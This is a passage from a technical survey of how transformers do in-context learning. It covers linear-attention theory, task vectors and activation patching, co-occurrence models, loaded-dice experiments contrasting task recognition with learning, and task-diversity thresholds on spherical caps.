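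The model trained on both subspaces succeeds at every angle if its prompts are long enough. The best linear attention weights compute

prediction = x_query · A((x₁y₁ + … + x_m y_m) / m)

where A is a fixed matrix. The inputs have independent entries with variance one, so the average in brackets approaches w as the number of demonstrations m grows. A then removes whatever lies outside the directions that training covered. After training on both subspaces, A keeps everything in their combined span, including the north-east task. After training on east and west alone, it keeps only the eastern part. For a test task at angle θ, a share of sin²θ of its squared length is lost, which is half at 45 degrees, and no number of demonstrations can recover it.

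The theorem also gives a minimum prompt length. With one-dimensional subspaces and no noise, training prompts need more than 27 demonstrations to bring the expected squared error below 0.1, and test prompts must be at least as long. For five-dimensional subspaces, the threshold is 539. Proposition 1 requires far fewer demonstrations because Bu and colleagues' transformer only has to find a label to copy, while the model here has to estimate a vector of real numbers.

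Kwon and colleagues' result permits a wider range of combinations, though, including those with negative weights, because a subspace that contains w also contains −w. Their model has no fixed polarity that a negative weight could violate.

For technical reasons, the training tasks also include a tiny amount of variation in every other direction, so strictly speaking they span the whole space. The single-subspace model still fails because A gives almost no weight to directions in which the training tasks hardly vary. The model can use a direction in a new task only if that direction makes up a substantial part of some training tasks.

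This success also depends on a limitation of linear attention. A predictor that fitted the training mixture perfectly would estimate which of the two subspaces each prompt came from, and would do badly on the north-east task for the reason given by the Bayesian argument. Linear attention applies the same A to every prompt, so it can't choose between the subspaces and has to keep both parts.

Kwon and colleagues also experimented with GPT-2, a full transformer, which is not limited in this way. They trained it on curves of the form cos(kπx), multiplied by random amounts. When training used only k = 1, the error grew as the test curves moved towards mixtures with k = 2 and k = 3. When training used all three values of k, but only one in each prompt, the error was negligible for every mixture they tested. On the linear tasks, GPT-2's error fell almost to zero at all angles as the test prompts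 grew longer. The theorem cannot explain this result, but GPT-2 may have failed to fit the training mixture fully, as in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues and of Goddard and colleagues.

Kwon and colleagues propose that in-context learning often appears to go beyond the training data because the test task lies in the span of the training tasks. They attribute the abilities of large language models to the diversity of the models' training text. In their regression problems, a task is a vector by definition, so they can check whether it lies in the span. Checking this for a language model would require representing a task, such as naming a country's capital, as a vector.

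## Task vectors: adding a task to a word

Language models appear to represent some tasks as vectors. In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson ran a model on a prompt with demonstrations and copied its internal vector at the separator after them, such as the arrow in "France ->". When they pasted the vector into a run without demonstrations, the model did the task from the first prompt. The blog post *task vectors and analogy making in llms* describes this as simple copying and pasting. For French-to-English translation, the copied vector decoded into tokens such as "English" and "translate", neither of which appeared in the prompt.

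Other researchers soon found similar vectors. As Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, recount, Todd and colleagues built theirs by combining the outputs of the attention heads that mattered most for the task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that some factual tasks amount to addition:

answer ≈ query word + task vector

Adding a transformer's task vector for capital cities to its internal vector for "Poland" gives "Warsaw", and adding it to the vector for "China" gives "Beijing". Similarly, in word2vec, Paris − France + Poland is close to Warsaw. But a word2vec user has to supply "Paris − France" by hand, while a transformer computes the task vector from its prompt.

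### A theory of the addition

*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, the 2025 follow-up to Bu and colleagues' paper, explains how training could produce this addition. Its data model gives each task a high-level direction a and a low-level direction b. All these directions are orthogonal and have length one. Leaving aside noise and other concepts, the vectors are

query word = 0.1a ± b

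answer = a ± b

So a and b resemble the concept and label parts of the 2024 model, but a query word now contains only a little of a. The paper bases this on a plot of GPT-2's internal vectors, in which the vectors for capitals differ from those for their countries by roughly the task vector, and the country vectors contain little of it. Suppose a stands for "capital", +b for China and Beijing, and −b for Japan and Tokyo.

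The transformer has one attention layer and a residual stream. Attention produces a weighted sum z of the value vectors of all the tokens before the query. Normalisation then scales z to length one, and the residual stream adds the query word:

h = query word + z / ‖z‖

If the task vector z points along a, then for "China" h = 0.1a + b + a = 1.1a + b. The model scores each token by the dot product of h and that token's output vector, which has length one. "Beijing" scores (1.1 + 1)/√2 ≈ 1.48, and no other token scores above 1.11. Without the task vector, h would be 0.1a + b, and "China" would score highest.

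The 2024 model couldn't answer "Japan Tokyo, China" correctly, because the only demonstration has the opposite value to the query. Here the value comes from the query word through the residual stream, and the demonstration only has to supply *a*. This is closer to the example from the introduction, where neither Tokyo nor Paris contains any information about Beijing.

The newer model is more realistic in other ways. Words and labels are separate tokens, the weight matrices start from random numbers, and the transformer outputs a token from a vocabulary instead of the sign of one number. However, the model leaves out the ReLU network, and it builds the facts into the vectors by assuming that China and Beijing have the same b. The theory therefore explains how a transformer infers that a prompt is about capitals, but not how it learns which city is the capital of China.

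### Panda or peony

The same addition decides between "panda" and "peony" after the ambiguous prompt "Japan sakura, China". Write a_s and b_s for the national symbol task and a_f and b_f for the national flower task. The word "China" contains parts of both:

China = 0.1a_s + b_s + 0.1a_f + b_f

"Panda" is a_s + b_s and "peony" is a_f + b_f, each scaled to length one. The following table gives their scores for different task vectors.

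| Added to "China" | Score of "panda" | Score of "peony" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| a_s (national symbol) | 1.48 | 0.78 |
| a_f (national flower) | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| Half of each | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The word itself doesn't favour either answer, so the task vector determines the answer. If the demonstrations fit both concepts equally well, attention produces a mixture and the two answers tie. A second demonstration that fits only the flower task shifts the mixture towards "peony".

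Adding a_s leaves the other parts of "China" in place, including b_f. If the vocabulary contained the full vector for "China", scaled to length one, it would score 1.49, slightly more than "panda". The 2025 paper allows words in the prompt to carry several concepts, but it avoids this problem by including only single-task versions of them in the output vocabulary. It notes that full versions would need further assumptions.

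### Why questions work better than word pairs as training data

The paper compares two kinds of training data. The first is prompts like "Japan Tokyo, France Paris, China", where the transformer must predict the last answer. The second is single questions with answers, such as "What is the capital of Japan? Tokyo". In the model, a question consists of common words, one token that carries the task direction a ("capital"), and finally the query word. A plain statement, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", would work equally well.

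Testing uses prompts with demonstrations in both cases, so one might expect word pairs to be the better preparation. In fact, only training on questions works. The difference between the answer and the query word is

(a ± b) − (0.1a ± b) = 0.9a

so a is all that attention needs to add. In a question, the tokens before the query word contain a and some irrelevant words, but no b. Training therefore strengthens the value matrix along a and teaches attention to focus on the token that carries it.

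In a prompt made of word pairs, the earlier tokens also contain low-level parts. In a finite training set, some of these parts happen to occur with particular answers more often than others do, and the value matrix learns to pass them on. The result is a mix of a and b. Suppose that a prompt with Tokyo as a demonstration gives z in equal parts a and −b. For the query "China", h is then about 0.81a + 0.29b. The model answers "capital", the token for a alone, because it scores 0.81 and "Beijing" scores 0.78.

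In the simulation, which had two tasks and 200 training examples, the model trained on word pairs still had a test error of 0.2 after 5,000 steps. The error of the model trained on questions quickly fell to zero in a 2,000-step run. A third model, trained on prompts that contained several questions with their answers, also stayed at 0.2. This suggests that the other examples in the training prompts cause the problem, and that phrasing them as questions doesn't help.

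The proof tracks how strongly the value matrix responds to the vector a. At first this response grows at a steady rate. Once it makes up most of the length of z, normalisation divides each further update by the response, which then grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps. The model trained on questions reaches any target error ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), while the error of the model trained on pairs stays above a constant.

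The theorem also requires at least about log(1/ε)/(2 log K) demonstrations, where K is the number of tasks. This is because any other concept appears in a given word with probability 1/K, so the chance that it appears in both words of all J demonstrations is 1/K²ᴶ. With 100 tasks and one demonstration, that chance is one in 10,000.

The failure on word pairs is compatible with the 2024 paper, where a transformer trained on word pairs learned to make almost no errors. That transformer gets its answers by copying low-level parts from the labels, and it has no residual stream for them to interfere with. The 2025 result therefore shows a problem with word pairs as training data only for one way of solving the task. Language models train on text of all kinds, including many statements that name the relation, so the comparison at least makes it plausible that they could learn task vectors without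 practising on prompts full of demonstrations.

### New tasks in the 2025 theory

Proposition 3.4 of the paper describes how test data can differ from the training questions. Each new task direction a* must be a conic combination of the old ones. All new directions must have length one and be orthogonal to one another, but new low-level directions and irrelevant tokens are otherwise unrestricted. There can be no more new tasks than old ones. For example, with four old tasks, the test could use two new ones, (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₃ + a₄)/√2.

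The freedom in low-level directions is the main gain over the 2024 result. There, the feed-forward network had to recognise the sign of every new label part. Now a new part b* goes straight through the residual stream:

(0.1a + b*) + a = 1.1a + b*

The transformer never has to process b*, so it doesn't matter whether b* is b₂ − b₃ (scaled to length one) or lies outside everything in the training data. The new theory also no longer assumes a common positive-negative polarity or requires a matching demonstration.

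Under the earlier classification, a new b* is a new input for a known task, while a₁ with b₂, or a blend of a₁ and a₂, is a recombined task. The model still can't do a task whose direction is separate from all the old ones, because training hasn't fitted the value matrix to pass that direction on. The rule against negative weights seems stricter than necessary here, since the value matrix is linear and should pass on −a₁ as well as it does a₁.

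The second half of the proposition allows a prompt to have several shared concepts, as long as there are fewer than four. The transformer then forms a weighted average of their task directions, which the paper compares to a set of posterior beliefs about the task. The prompt can have any length and any distribution of other concepts, as long as the total number of concepts in it stays within a limit. As printed, this limit is impossible to meet, because it requires the total to be much smaller than a tenth of the number of demonstrations, but every word has at least the shared concept. Presumably the limit should count only the other concepts.

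The paper covers factual recall with single-token answers and doesn't claim to explain multi-token answers or more complex tasks. It also acknowledges that treating task vectors as concepts is an idealisation, because Merullo and co-authors' vector for capitals does not exactly match GPT-2's representation of the word "capital".

### Co-occurrence as a simpler explanation

A much simpler model, continuous bag of words (CBOW), can also complete some of these prompts. CBOW predicts each word from the average of the vectors of the surrounding words. It has no attention and ignores word order. *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (Wibisono and Wang, 2024) studies a version that averages over all the other words in the sentence.

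For a prompt with ℓ demonstrations, the score of a candidate word with output vector u is

u · (query vector + sum of the demonstration vectors) / (2ℓ + 1)

This is also a query plus a task term. The query raises the scores of words that often appear near "China", and the demonstrations raise the scores of words that appear near other capitals, so both can raise the score of "Beijing". But CBOW doesn't separate the task from the particular cities in the demonstrations; it only needs the right words to have occurred together.

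Wibisono and Wang's first theorem assumes that every training sentence contains one country-capital pair and some filler words. After training with squared loss, the model gives the right capital if and only if the prompt is short enough. A prompt with ℓ demonstrations has 2ℓ + 1 words, and for ten countries, 20 filler words and eight-word sentences, this length must be below about 8.7. The model therefore answers correctly with three demonstrations but predicts a filler word with four. The demonstrations don't help in this setting, because all the evidence for "Beijing" comes from "China", and each extra pair dilutes it.

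Demonstrations matter when countries have two relations, such as capital and currency. If each training sentence contains two capital pairs or two currency pairs, a second theorem shows that CBOW favors the relation used in the prompt. After "Japan yen, France euro, China", it would rank "yuan" above "Beijing". In simulations where sentences had at most one pair and the filler words did not depend on the relation, the model chose between the two relations roughly at chance. When some filler words were more common with one relation, accuracy could reach 100%.

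These results depend heavily on the training data. With the usual cross-entropy loss, accuracy was zero when every sentence had exactly one pair, but almost perfect when half of the sentences had no pairs. Wibisono and Wang attribute the zero accuracy to the loss function and consider it unrealistic for every sentence to have exactly one pair.

Wibisono and Wang also tested LLaMA 2 on capitals, using six demonstrations. Its accuracy was 96% for countries whose capital is also their largest city, but only 58% for the others. For US states, the figures were 84% and 69%. In the country prompts, half of the demonstrations had a capital that wasn't the largest city, so the prompts indicated the right relation. The gap fits an account based on co-occurrence, since large cities appear more often in text. But a model that used a task vector could show the same gap if it had learned the common pairs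 better, and Wibisono and Wang say that their theory does not show how transformers do in-context learning.

Co-occurrence cannot explain every kind of in-context learning, because some tasks, such as giving the first letter of a word, involve pairs that don't often appear together. For such tasks, Wibisono and Wang prove that a model needs information about word positions to extend a pattern to new tokens. They also describe two failures that occur with any architecture. In one, each training sequence repeats the pattern set by its first few tokens, and the model fails to repeat a pattern it has never seen. In the other, the training sentences contain the relevant word pairs, but only in fixed positions, and the model cannot complete the analogy in a prompt.

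The co-occurrence account therefore explains less about unseen tasks than the 2025 theory does. It explains how a model that already knows "China" goes with "Beijing" could handle an unfamiliar prompt format. It doesn't explain how the model could handle a new relation between familiar words, because the model would have no learned co-occurrences to use.

### Patching a small part of the vector

If pretrained models work with a limited set of task directions, changing only those directions should change the task. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B with 34 relations from CounterFact, a dataset of facts. Each prompt had 12 demonstrations. For every clean prompt, they made a corrupted version that no longer showed a consistent relation, for example by shuffling the answers.

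They then used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the corresponding part from another run. Replacing the whole vector at the query token had almost no effect in layers 0 to 14 and a large effect after layer 21. They chose layer 30, near the end of the network, for the main experiments.

To find the relevant subspace, they measured how the vectors at the query token varied together with the output vectors of the correct answers. They kept the fewest directions that accounted for 98% of this shared variation, which was 68 to 73 out of 4,096. If P is the projection onto this subspace, the patched vector is

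corrupted vector + P(clean vector − corrupted vector)

The table below shows the results, including for Qwen2.5-7B and for a test where Llama had to infer from examples like "water → eau" that the task was translation into French. In that test, the "corrupted" prompt contained Spanish examples.

| | Llama, facts | Qwen, facts | Llama, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of subspace | 73 of 4,096 | 45 of 3,584 | 92 of 4,096 |
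| Accuracy without patching | 40.0% | 32.5% | near 0% |
| Accuracy with the clean prompt | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |
| Whole vector patched | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Only the subspace patched | 60.5% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| Only the rest patched | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |

For facts in Llama, patching the subspace recovered 20.5 of the 26 percentage points lost (78.8%), while patching the other 4,023 dimensions recovered none. Patching the subspace recovered 83.7% of the loss in Qwen but only 40.5% for French.

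Tang and colleagues also swapped relations. They took an entity with two known relations, ran the model on a prompt for one, and inserted the subspace component from a prompt for the other. In Llama, 58.8% of answers switched to the inserted relation, compared with 2.5% without any intervention, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size, and 3.3% with a subspace estimated from an unrelated task. In Qwen, 59% switched in one direction and 56% in the other, compared with 8% and 5% when they replaced everything except the subspace.

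The controls show that these directions are special, but what they encode is less certain. Tang and colleagues note from earlier research that patching a subspace can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace for the computation. Matched controls make it unlikely that size alone explains the effect, but they don't rule out the possibility that the model doesn't normally use these directions for the task.

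The other reason is that the experiment may have moved answers instead of tasks. The researchers estimated the subspace from the output vectors of correct answers, and patched it near the end of the network from a run with the same query. By then the clean run may already have computed "Beijing", and copying that would restore the correct answer without any task vector. The swaps have the same problem, because they use the same entity in both runs. The size of the subspace also suggests that the patch moved answers, since fixed vectors for 34 relations can span at most 34 dimensions, about half the number found. A cleaner test would patch from a run on "Japan" into a run on "China". The output should then be "Beijing" if the patch carries the task, or "Tokyo" if it carries the answer.

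Some of the other results do suggest that the subspace holds information about the relation. For example, Tang and colleagues rewrote prompts as symbols, questions or ordinary sentences. The vectors grouped clearly by relation and not at all by format within the subspace, but grouped more by format outside it. However, answers to questions about capitals are all cities, so copied answers might also group by relation.

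The remaining dimensions also carry some of the signal. In another experiment, the researchers took the change that demonstrations cause in the model's state and added either the part inside the subspace or the rest to a run without demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations rose from one to 12, accuracy increased from 51% to about 66% with the subspace part and from 39% to 58% with the rest. Tang and colleagues therefore describe the subspace as the dominant, but not the only, carrier of the recoverable signal.

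### Tasks that are not additions

Simple addition fails for some ordinary tasks, such as turning each day of the week into the next. If adding a vector v did this, adding it seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, so v would have to be zero. The same applies to any task that eventually leads back to its first input. A real model can do more with an inserted vector because later layers process it further, but experiments show that this also has limits.

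Xiong and colleagues compared several ways of extracting a task from eight demonstrations and applying it to prompts without demonstrations. The next table gives some of their results for Qwen3-4B, which had zero accuracy on all four tasks without demonstrations or an intervention.

| Task | With demonstrations | Hendel's task vector | Todd's function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
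| Uppercase | 100% | 92.2% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Translation | 69.5% | 43.8% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Reversing a sequence | 43.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 39.1% |
| Removing duplicates | 24.2% | 0% | 16.4% | 17.2% |

Fixed vectors do well on converting to uppercase but mostly fail on reversal and removing duplicates, where the output depends on the details of the input. In one exception, Todd's method reached 57% on removing duplicates in the larger Qwen3-8B, compared with 77% for demonstrations.

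The task operator in the last column is Xiong and colleagues' own method. It follows from the way softmax divides attention between the demonstrations and everything else. If w is the share that goes to everything else, the output u of an attention head is exactly

u = w u′ + b

where u′ is what the head would output if it couldn't see the demonstrations, and b is what it retrieves from them. (This b is unrelated to the low-level directions above.) A head that gives 70% of its attention to demonstrations has w = 0.3. Demonstrations thus add something to a head's output and also shrink what was there before. The method averages w and b over several inputs and applies them to new ones.

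When Xiong and colleagues restricted the intervention to the fixed words around the query, using w and b together gave 67% on translation, but using either alone gave 0%. This shows that the combined effect of demonstrations on the attention heads isn't only an addition. It doesn't rule out translation by addition, since Hendel's single vector still reached 44%.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation for such failures. They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single demonstration distilled from all those in the prompt. In linear attention, one demonstration with input x and output y gives the prediction y (x · x_query), which is a multiple of y for any query. A single demonstration can therefore represent only a rank-one mapping, whose outputs all lie along one line, but a task such as reversal requires many independent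 output directions.

This limit concerns the kind of vector that demonstrations produce. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) shows that optimising a vector directly lets it hold more. It describes training a single vector to make a model perform several tasks, with the prompt giving only a task number and an input. How many tasks one vector can hold is still an open question.

### When the prompt changes the word's own vector

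Addition also requires the query word's vector to contain the information that the answer depends on. "China" can lead to "Beijing" because the model already associates them. But if a prompt uses a scrambled order of the weekdays in which Monday follows Wednesday, the usual vector for "Wednesday" doesn't contain that relation. The model has to build it from the prompt before using it.

David and Fomin found that large models rearrange the weekdays to fit such a declared order. To test whether the models use this arrangement, they replaced the internal activation for one day with that for another. The model then answered with the day that followed the replacement day in the declared order, so the new arrangement has a causal role.

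The models could form a structure without starting from a stored one. When David and Fomin described a four-level tree of arbitrary tokens, distances between the tokens' representations correlated with differences in depth at 0.73 in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.63 in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen. Of the smaller models, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen kept the normal order of the days, and Llama-3.1-8B did not form the declared order.

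This is harder for a theory that starts from fixed word vectors to explain than any recombination of known features, because the relevant relation exists only in the prompt. However, these prompts state the rule, whereas in in-context learning the model has to infer it from examples. In a 2025 experiment that David and Fomin discuss, Core Francisco Park and colleagues taught models a new arrangement of the weekdays using only examples. The new structure appeared in the models' representations, but the normal order remained the stronger pattern.

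## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

A task vector can encode which familiar task a prompt calls for, but some prompts call for a task that never occurred in training. A model could recognise the closest task it knows or work out the new one from the demonstrations. Azizian and Hasan similarly divide in-context learning into selecting the right task and generalising to unseen ones. Both routes can lead to a correct answer, so success on a recombined task doesn't by itself show which one a model took.

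### Three loaded dice

The difference between recognising a known task and learning a new one is easy to calculate with loaded dice. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, and Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next roll of a die from earlier rolls. The task is the die's list of face probabilities, and the earlier rolls serve as demonstrations.

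Suppose that training uses only three six-sided dice. Die A shows a one half of the time, die B a two and die C a three, and every other face has a probability of 0.1. A model that recognises dice weights the three by how well they fit the rolls. A one is five times as likely from A as from B or C, so the weights on A, B and C are proportional to

5^(number of ones), 5^(number of twos), 5^(number of threes)

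and the prediction is the weighted average of the three dice. A model that learns dice can ignore the training set and count:

probability of a face = (times it has come up + 1) / (rolls so far + 6)

This is the best possible prediction if every conceivable die was equally likely beforehand.

After the rolls 1, 1, 2, 4, 1 from die A, recognition puts 95% of the weight on A and gives a one a probability of 0.48, close to the true 0.5. Counting gives it 0.36. But if a new die shows a six half of the time, recognition never gives a six a probability above 0.1, because no known die shows a six more often than that. If 100 rolls of the new die include twelve ones, nine twos, nine threes and 50 sixes, recognition puts 98% of the weight on A, while counting gives a six a probability of 0.48.

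| New die | Weights on A, B and C that produce it |
|---|---|
| One and two at 0.3 each, the rest at 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| One at 0.6, two and three at 0.05 each, the rest at 0.1 | 1.25, −0.125, −0.125 |
| Six at 0.5, the rest at 0.1 | None |

For dice, the weights must add up to one, so a conic combination is a weighted average. A weighted average of A, B and C can produce the first new die, and allowing negative weights would also produce the second. No weights can produce the third, because every combination of A, B and C gives a four, a five and a six the same probability. Mixing known tasks can therefore produce some new tasks but not all of them.

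As with "multiply by 1.5" in the regression example, recognition doesn't reliably find even the first die, because if ones lead twos by only three, the odds favour A by 125 to 1.

Recognition needs less evidence than learning. Cagnetta and Christensen show that identifying one of D random dice takes a number of rolls proportional to log D, after which the remaining error shrinks exponentially. For a new die with K faces, the extra loss after t rolls is about (K − 1)/(2t), so it falls much more slowly. On a new task, a model that only recognises tasks stops improving once it has settled on a known one, while a model that learns keeps improving with more demonstrations.

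### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard and colleagues studied when transformers learn tasks outside the region covered in training. Each task was a regression vector w of length one in ten dimensions, and the training tasks came from a spherical cap around a fixed direction, the pole. A cap with a half-angle of 90 degrees covers half the sphere, and 180 degrees covers all of it. The researchers trained 12 GPT-2-style models on prompts of 50 examples, one model for each half-angle from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. They then tested each model on five-degree bands of tasks at increasing distances from the pole.

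Models whose cap had a half-angle below about 120 degrees did well only inside it, while models with larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. This threshold rose to about 135 degrees when the answers contained noise with a variance of 0.25. The change was not completely abrupt, because models with caps of 45 degrees or more already had some success outside them.

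The Bayes-optimal estimator for the training tasks can't match this, because its estimate always lies within the cap. For a task 175 degrees from the pole, the nearest vector in a 120-degree cap is 55 degrees away, and using it as the estimate gives an expected squared error of about 0.85.

Goddard and colleagues also compared the models with ordinary least squares, which fits w to the demonstrations without using any knowledge of the training tasks. With few examples, models trained on small caps had lower error than least squares on tasks inside their cap. With many examples, the 15-degree model did worse than least squares. Models above the threshold performed similarly to least squares, but their error did not fall to exactly zero after ten examples, as the error of ten-dimensional least squares does when there is no noise.

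In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees contains about 94% of the sphere, leaving only about 6% unseen. But area alone doesn't explain the threshold, because it was also around 120 degrees in three dimensions, where the same cap contains only 75% of the sphere.

The threshold of 120 degrees that Goddard and colleagues found also doesn't match a simple rule about combinations of training tasks. Even a tiny cap contains ten independent directions, so sums with positive and negative weights can produce every task from a 15-degree cap, and a rule based on them would put the threshold near zero. Conic combinations, which don't allow negative weights, produce only the cap's own directions while the half-angle is under 90 degrees and every direction once it is over 90, so a conic rule would put the threshold at 90 degrees. At 120 degrees, for example, the opposite pole is the sum of two training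 vectors on opposite edges of the cap.

This is a problem for *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the theory of linear attention to explain such results. In that theory, a model can solve a new task only if it lies in the span of the training tasks. Linear attention also gives little weight to directions in which the training tasks hardly vary. This could explain the poor results for narrow caps, but it would predict gradual improvement instead of a threshold. The span condition does fit an experiment by Hill and co-authors that Goddard and colleagues discuss, in which transformers failed on tasks orthogonal to all the training tasks.

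### How many tasks, and how far apart

The idea of a task-diversity threshold comes from Raventós and colleagues' 2023 experiments, where transformers solved new regression tasks only after training on enough different ones. Goddard and colleagues treat the spread of the tasks as a second kind of diversity. To see how the two interact, they trained 480 models: four for each combination of 12 half-angles and ten task counts, from 4 to 2,048. They counted a loss below 1% of the possible maximum as success, and found three regions:

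- With few tasks, models failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, they succeeded inside it but failed near the opposite pole.
- With many tasks from a wide cap, they succeeded in both places.

A large number of similar tasks is therefore not enough. The threshold number of tasks rose with dimension in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, but the threshold angle in Goddard and colleagues' experiments stayed near 120 degrees across the dimensions they tried, and for models with two, three and ten layers.

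Other problems had thresholds too, at different angles.

| Problem | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|
| Linear regression without noise | 120° |
| Linear regression with noise | 135° |
| Classification by the sign of w · x | 135° |
| Small ReLU network, all weights from one sphere | 60° |
| Small ReLU network, a separate sphere for each layer | 135° |
| Linear regression, with the inputs limited to a cap instead of the tasks | 105° |

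In the nonlinear cases, the hidden rule is a small neural network with 12 weights, and the transformer has to infer its behaviour from examples. The two results for this network show how much the threshold depends on how one measures the distance between tasks. For linear tasks, the angle between vectors is a natural measure. Tasks such as translation and finding antonyms have no equally obvious measure, so the 120-degree figure can't be applied to language.

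### Known tasks as mixtures of task vectors

Test results alone do not show how a model represents the tasks. Yan and colleagues examined the internal vectors of transformers trained on dice, linear regression in six dimensions, Markov chains and bracket strings. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol, so a task is a table of those probabilities.

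They define a task vector as the average internal vector for a task after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. With three training tasks, the internal vectors in the first three experiments were approximately

overall average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + a part for the current symbol

where θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the task vectors. The weights β are never negative and add up to one, so one can picture the state as a point in a triangle with a task at each corner. As the context grew, the weights closely followed the true posterior probabilities of the tasks, and the point moved towards the correct corner. This is the recognition formula for dice in geometric form. The sum fits best in the middle layers. In the last layers of the regression and Markov models it fits less well, and for Markov chains the model's own prediction of the next symbol comes to dominate the vector.

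To test whether the model uses these weights, Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones. The output moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. For Markov chains, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When the researchers kept the same plane but swapped two corners, the divergence fell only to 0.14, so the individual task vectors matter as well as the plane they span.

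The experiment also shows that the later layers can produce a reasonable output for a blend of known tasks. This ability is useful for recombined tasks, but here the researchers chose the blend instead of having the model infer it from a prompt.

### New tasks outside the task-vector subspace

In a second set of experiments, three main tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10%. The test tasks were new but came from the same distribution as the training tasks, which makes this a milder test than testing on tasks from outside a cap.

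The models' predictions were closer to task recognition when there were few minor tasks, and closer to the best prediction from the context alone when there were many. That best prediction uses face counts for dice, transition counts for Markov chains, and a regularised form of least squares for regression. With many minor tasks, the same model still recognised the main tasks, and its internal vectors for new tasks were nearly orthogonal to the subspace of the main task vectors.

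Yan and colleagues then suppressed either the task-vector subspace or a second subspace, which they found by searching for directions that matter for minor tasks. The table gives the share of the benefit from context that each intervention removed. The share can exceed 100% because the interventions subtract more than the full component.

| | Task-vector subspace: main tasks | Task-vector subspace: new tasks | Second subspace: main tasks | Second subspace: new tasks |
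|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions removed only 2% to 3% of the benefit for new tasks. This is strong evidence that the two abilities use different parts of the internal vector, at least in the middle layers.

The two subspaces were bound to be orthogonal, because the search for the second one excluded the task-vector directions. In a separate test on Markov chains, Yan and colleagues searched without that restriction. From the third layer on, the directions that mattered most for new tasks overlapped with the task-vector subspace no more than random directions would. Early in training, the overlap in a middle layer was five to nine times the chance level, so the model learns this separation.

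A theorem in the same paper explains why some new tasks have to leave the task-vector subspace. Three task vectors span only a plane, but the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways. If the model represented all such dice in the plane, some very different dice would be almost at the same point. The later layers would then have to turn tiny differences in position into large differences in prediction, and the theorem assumes a limit on how sharply they can do that. An accurate model must therefore place some tasks outside the plane, at a distance that depends on how many more dimensions the predictions have than the subspace. The theorem doesn't require the new tasks to lie at right angles to the subspace. Yan and colleagues tentatively suggest that they do because a new task's contribution inside the subspace would disturb predictions for known tasks, so training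 pushes it out.

"Task diversity" is also a slightly misleading name for what drives the change, because each minor task gets less of the training data as the number of minor tasks grows. When Yan and colleagues kept each minor task's share constant in the Markov experiment, the model continued to rely on recognition with up to 256 minor tasks, the most they could test this way. The change also depends on model size. When the minor tasks' combined share was fixed, it came at about 30 minor tasks for the narrowest model and nearly 400 for the widest.

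### What success on a recombined task shows

By these standards, the recombination in Bu and colleagues' theory is closer to recognition than to learning. Their transformer finds a demonstration whose word matches the query along a label direction the model has already learned, then copies that demonstration's label, whose meaning never changes. One matching demonstration can be enough, whereas estimating the probabilities of a new die takes many rolls. In the group's 2025 follow-up, a blended task direction such as (a₁ + a₂)/√2 is in the span of the old directions, so the transformer can represent it without a second subspace.

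However, the transformer recognises a set of parts rather than a complete training task. No single training task would give the right answer, so success still rules out a model that can only choose from a list of them. Adding directions lets a small number of parts cover many tasks. But if the set of parts is fixed, the conic account has the same limit as the three dice, and the transformer cannot do a task that needs a new direction, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. The counting rule does not have this limit within its family, because it builds its estimate from the prompt.

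To show learning, an experiment therefore needs a task that no mixture of known tasks can produce, like the die loaded towards six. It must also show that the error keeps falling as more demonstrations are added.

### Pretrained models, and a case without task vectors

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The 12 known tasks were word tasks, such as translating into French or giving an antonym. Each had an unnatural counterpart, such as repeating a word ("runrun"), capitalising its last letter ("caT") or spelling the answer backwards.

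In each model, the task vectors explained the known tasks best at a layer 41% to 71% of the way through the network. At that layer, the subspace of task vectors explained 51% to 70% of the variation for known tasks. For the unnatural tasks, it explained at most 12% in 11 of the models. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, with 41%, but the figure for ordinary prose in that model was almost as high. In a smaller test with five known tasks, the task with the largest weight was the correct one about as often as chance after one demonstration, and at least 97% of the time after four.

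The models could often do the unnatural tasks too. Qwen2.5-7B repeated words correctly 73% of the time, compared with 60% for antonyms, so a position outside the subspace did not necessarily mean that the model failed.

These results resemble those from the small transformers but are much weaker evidence of two modes. The researchers did not intervene on the pretrained models, and they can't rule out that the training data included repeating a word. Because the subspace comes from only 12 tasks, a thirteenth might fall largely outside it even if the model had learned that task in training. The low figures show that the unnatural tasks differ from those 12, but they don't establish that the model learned them from the prompt.

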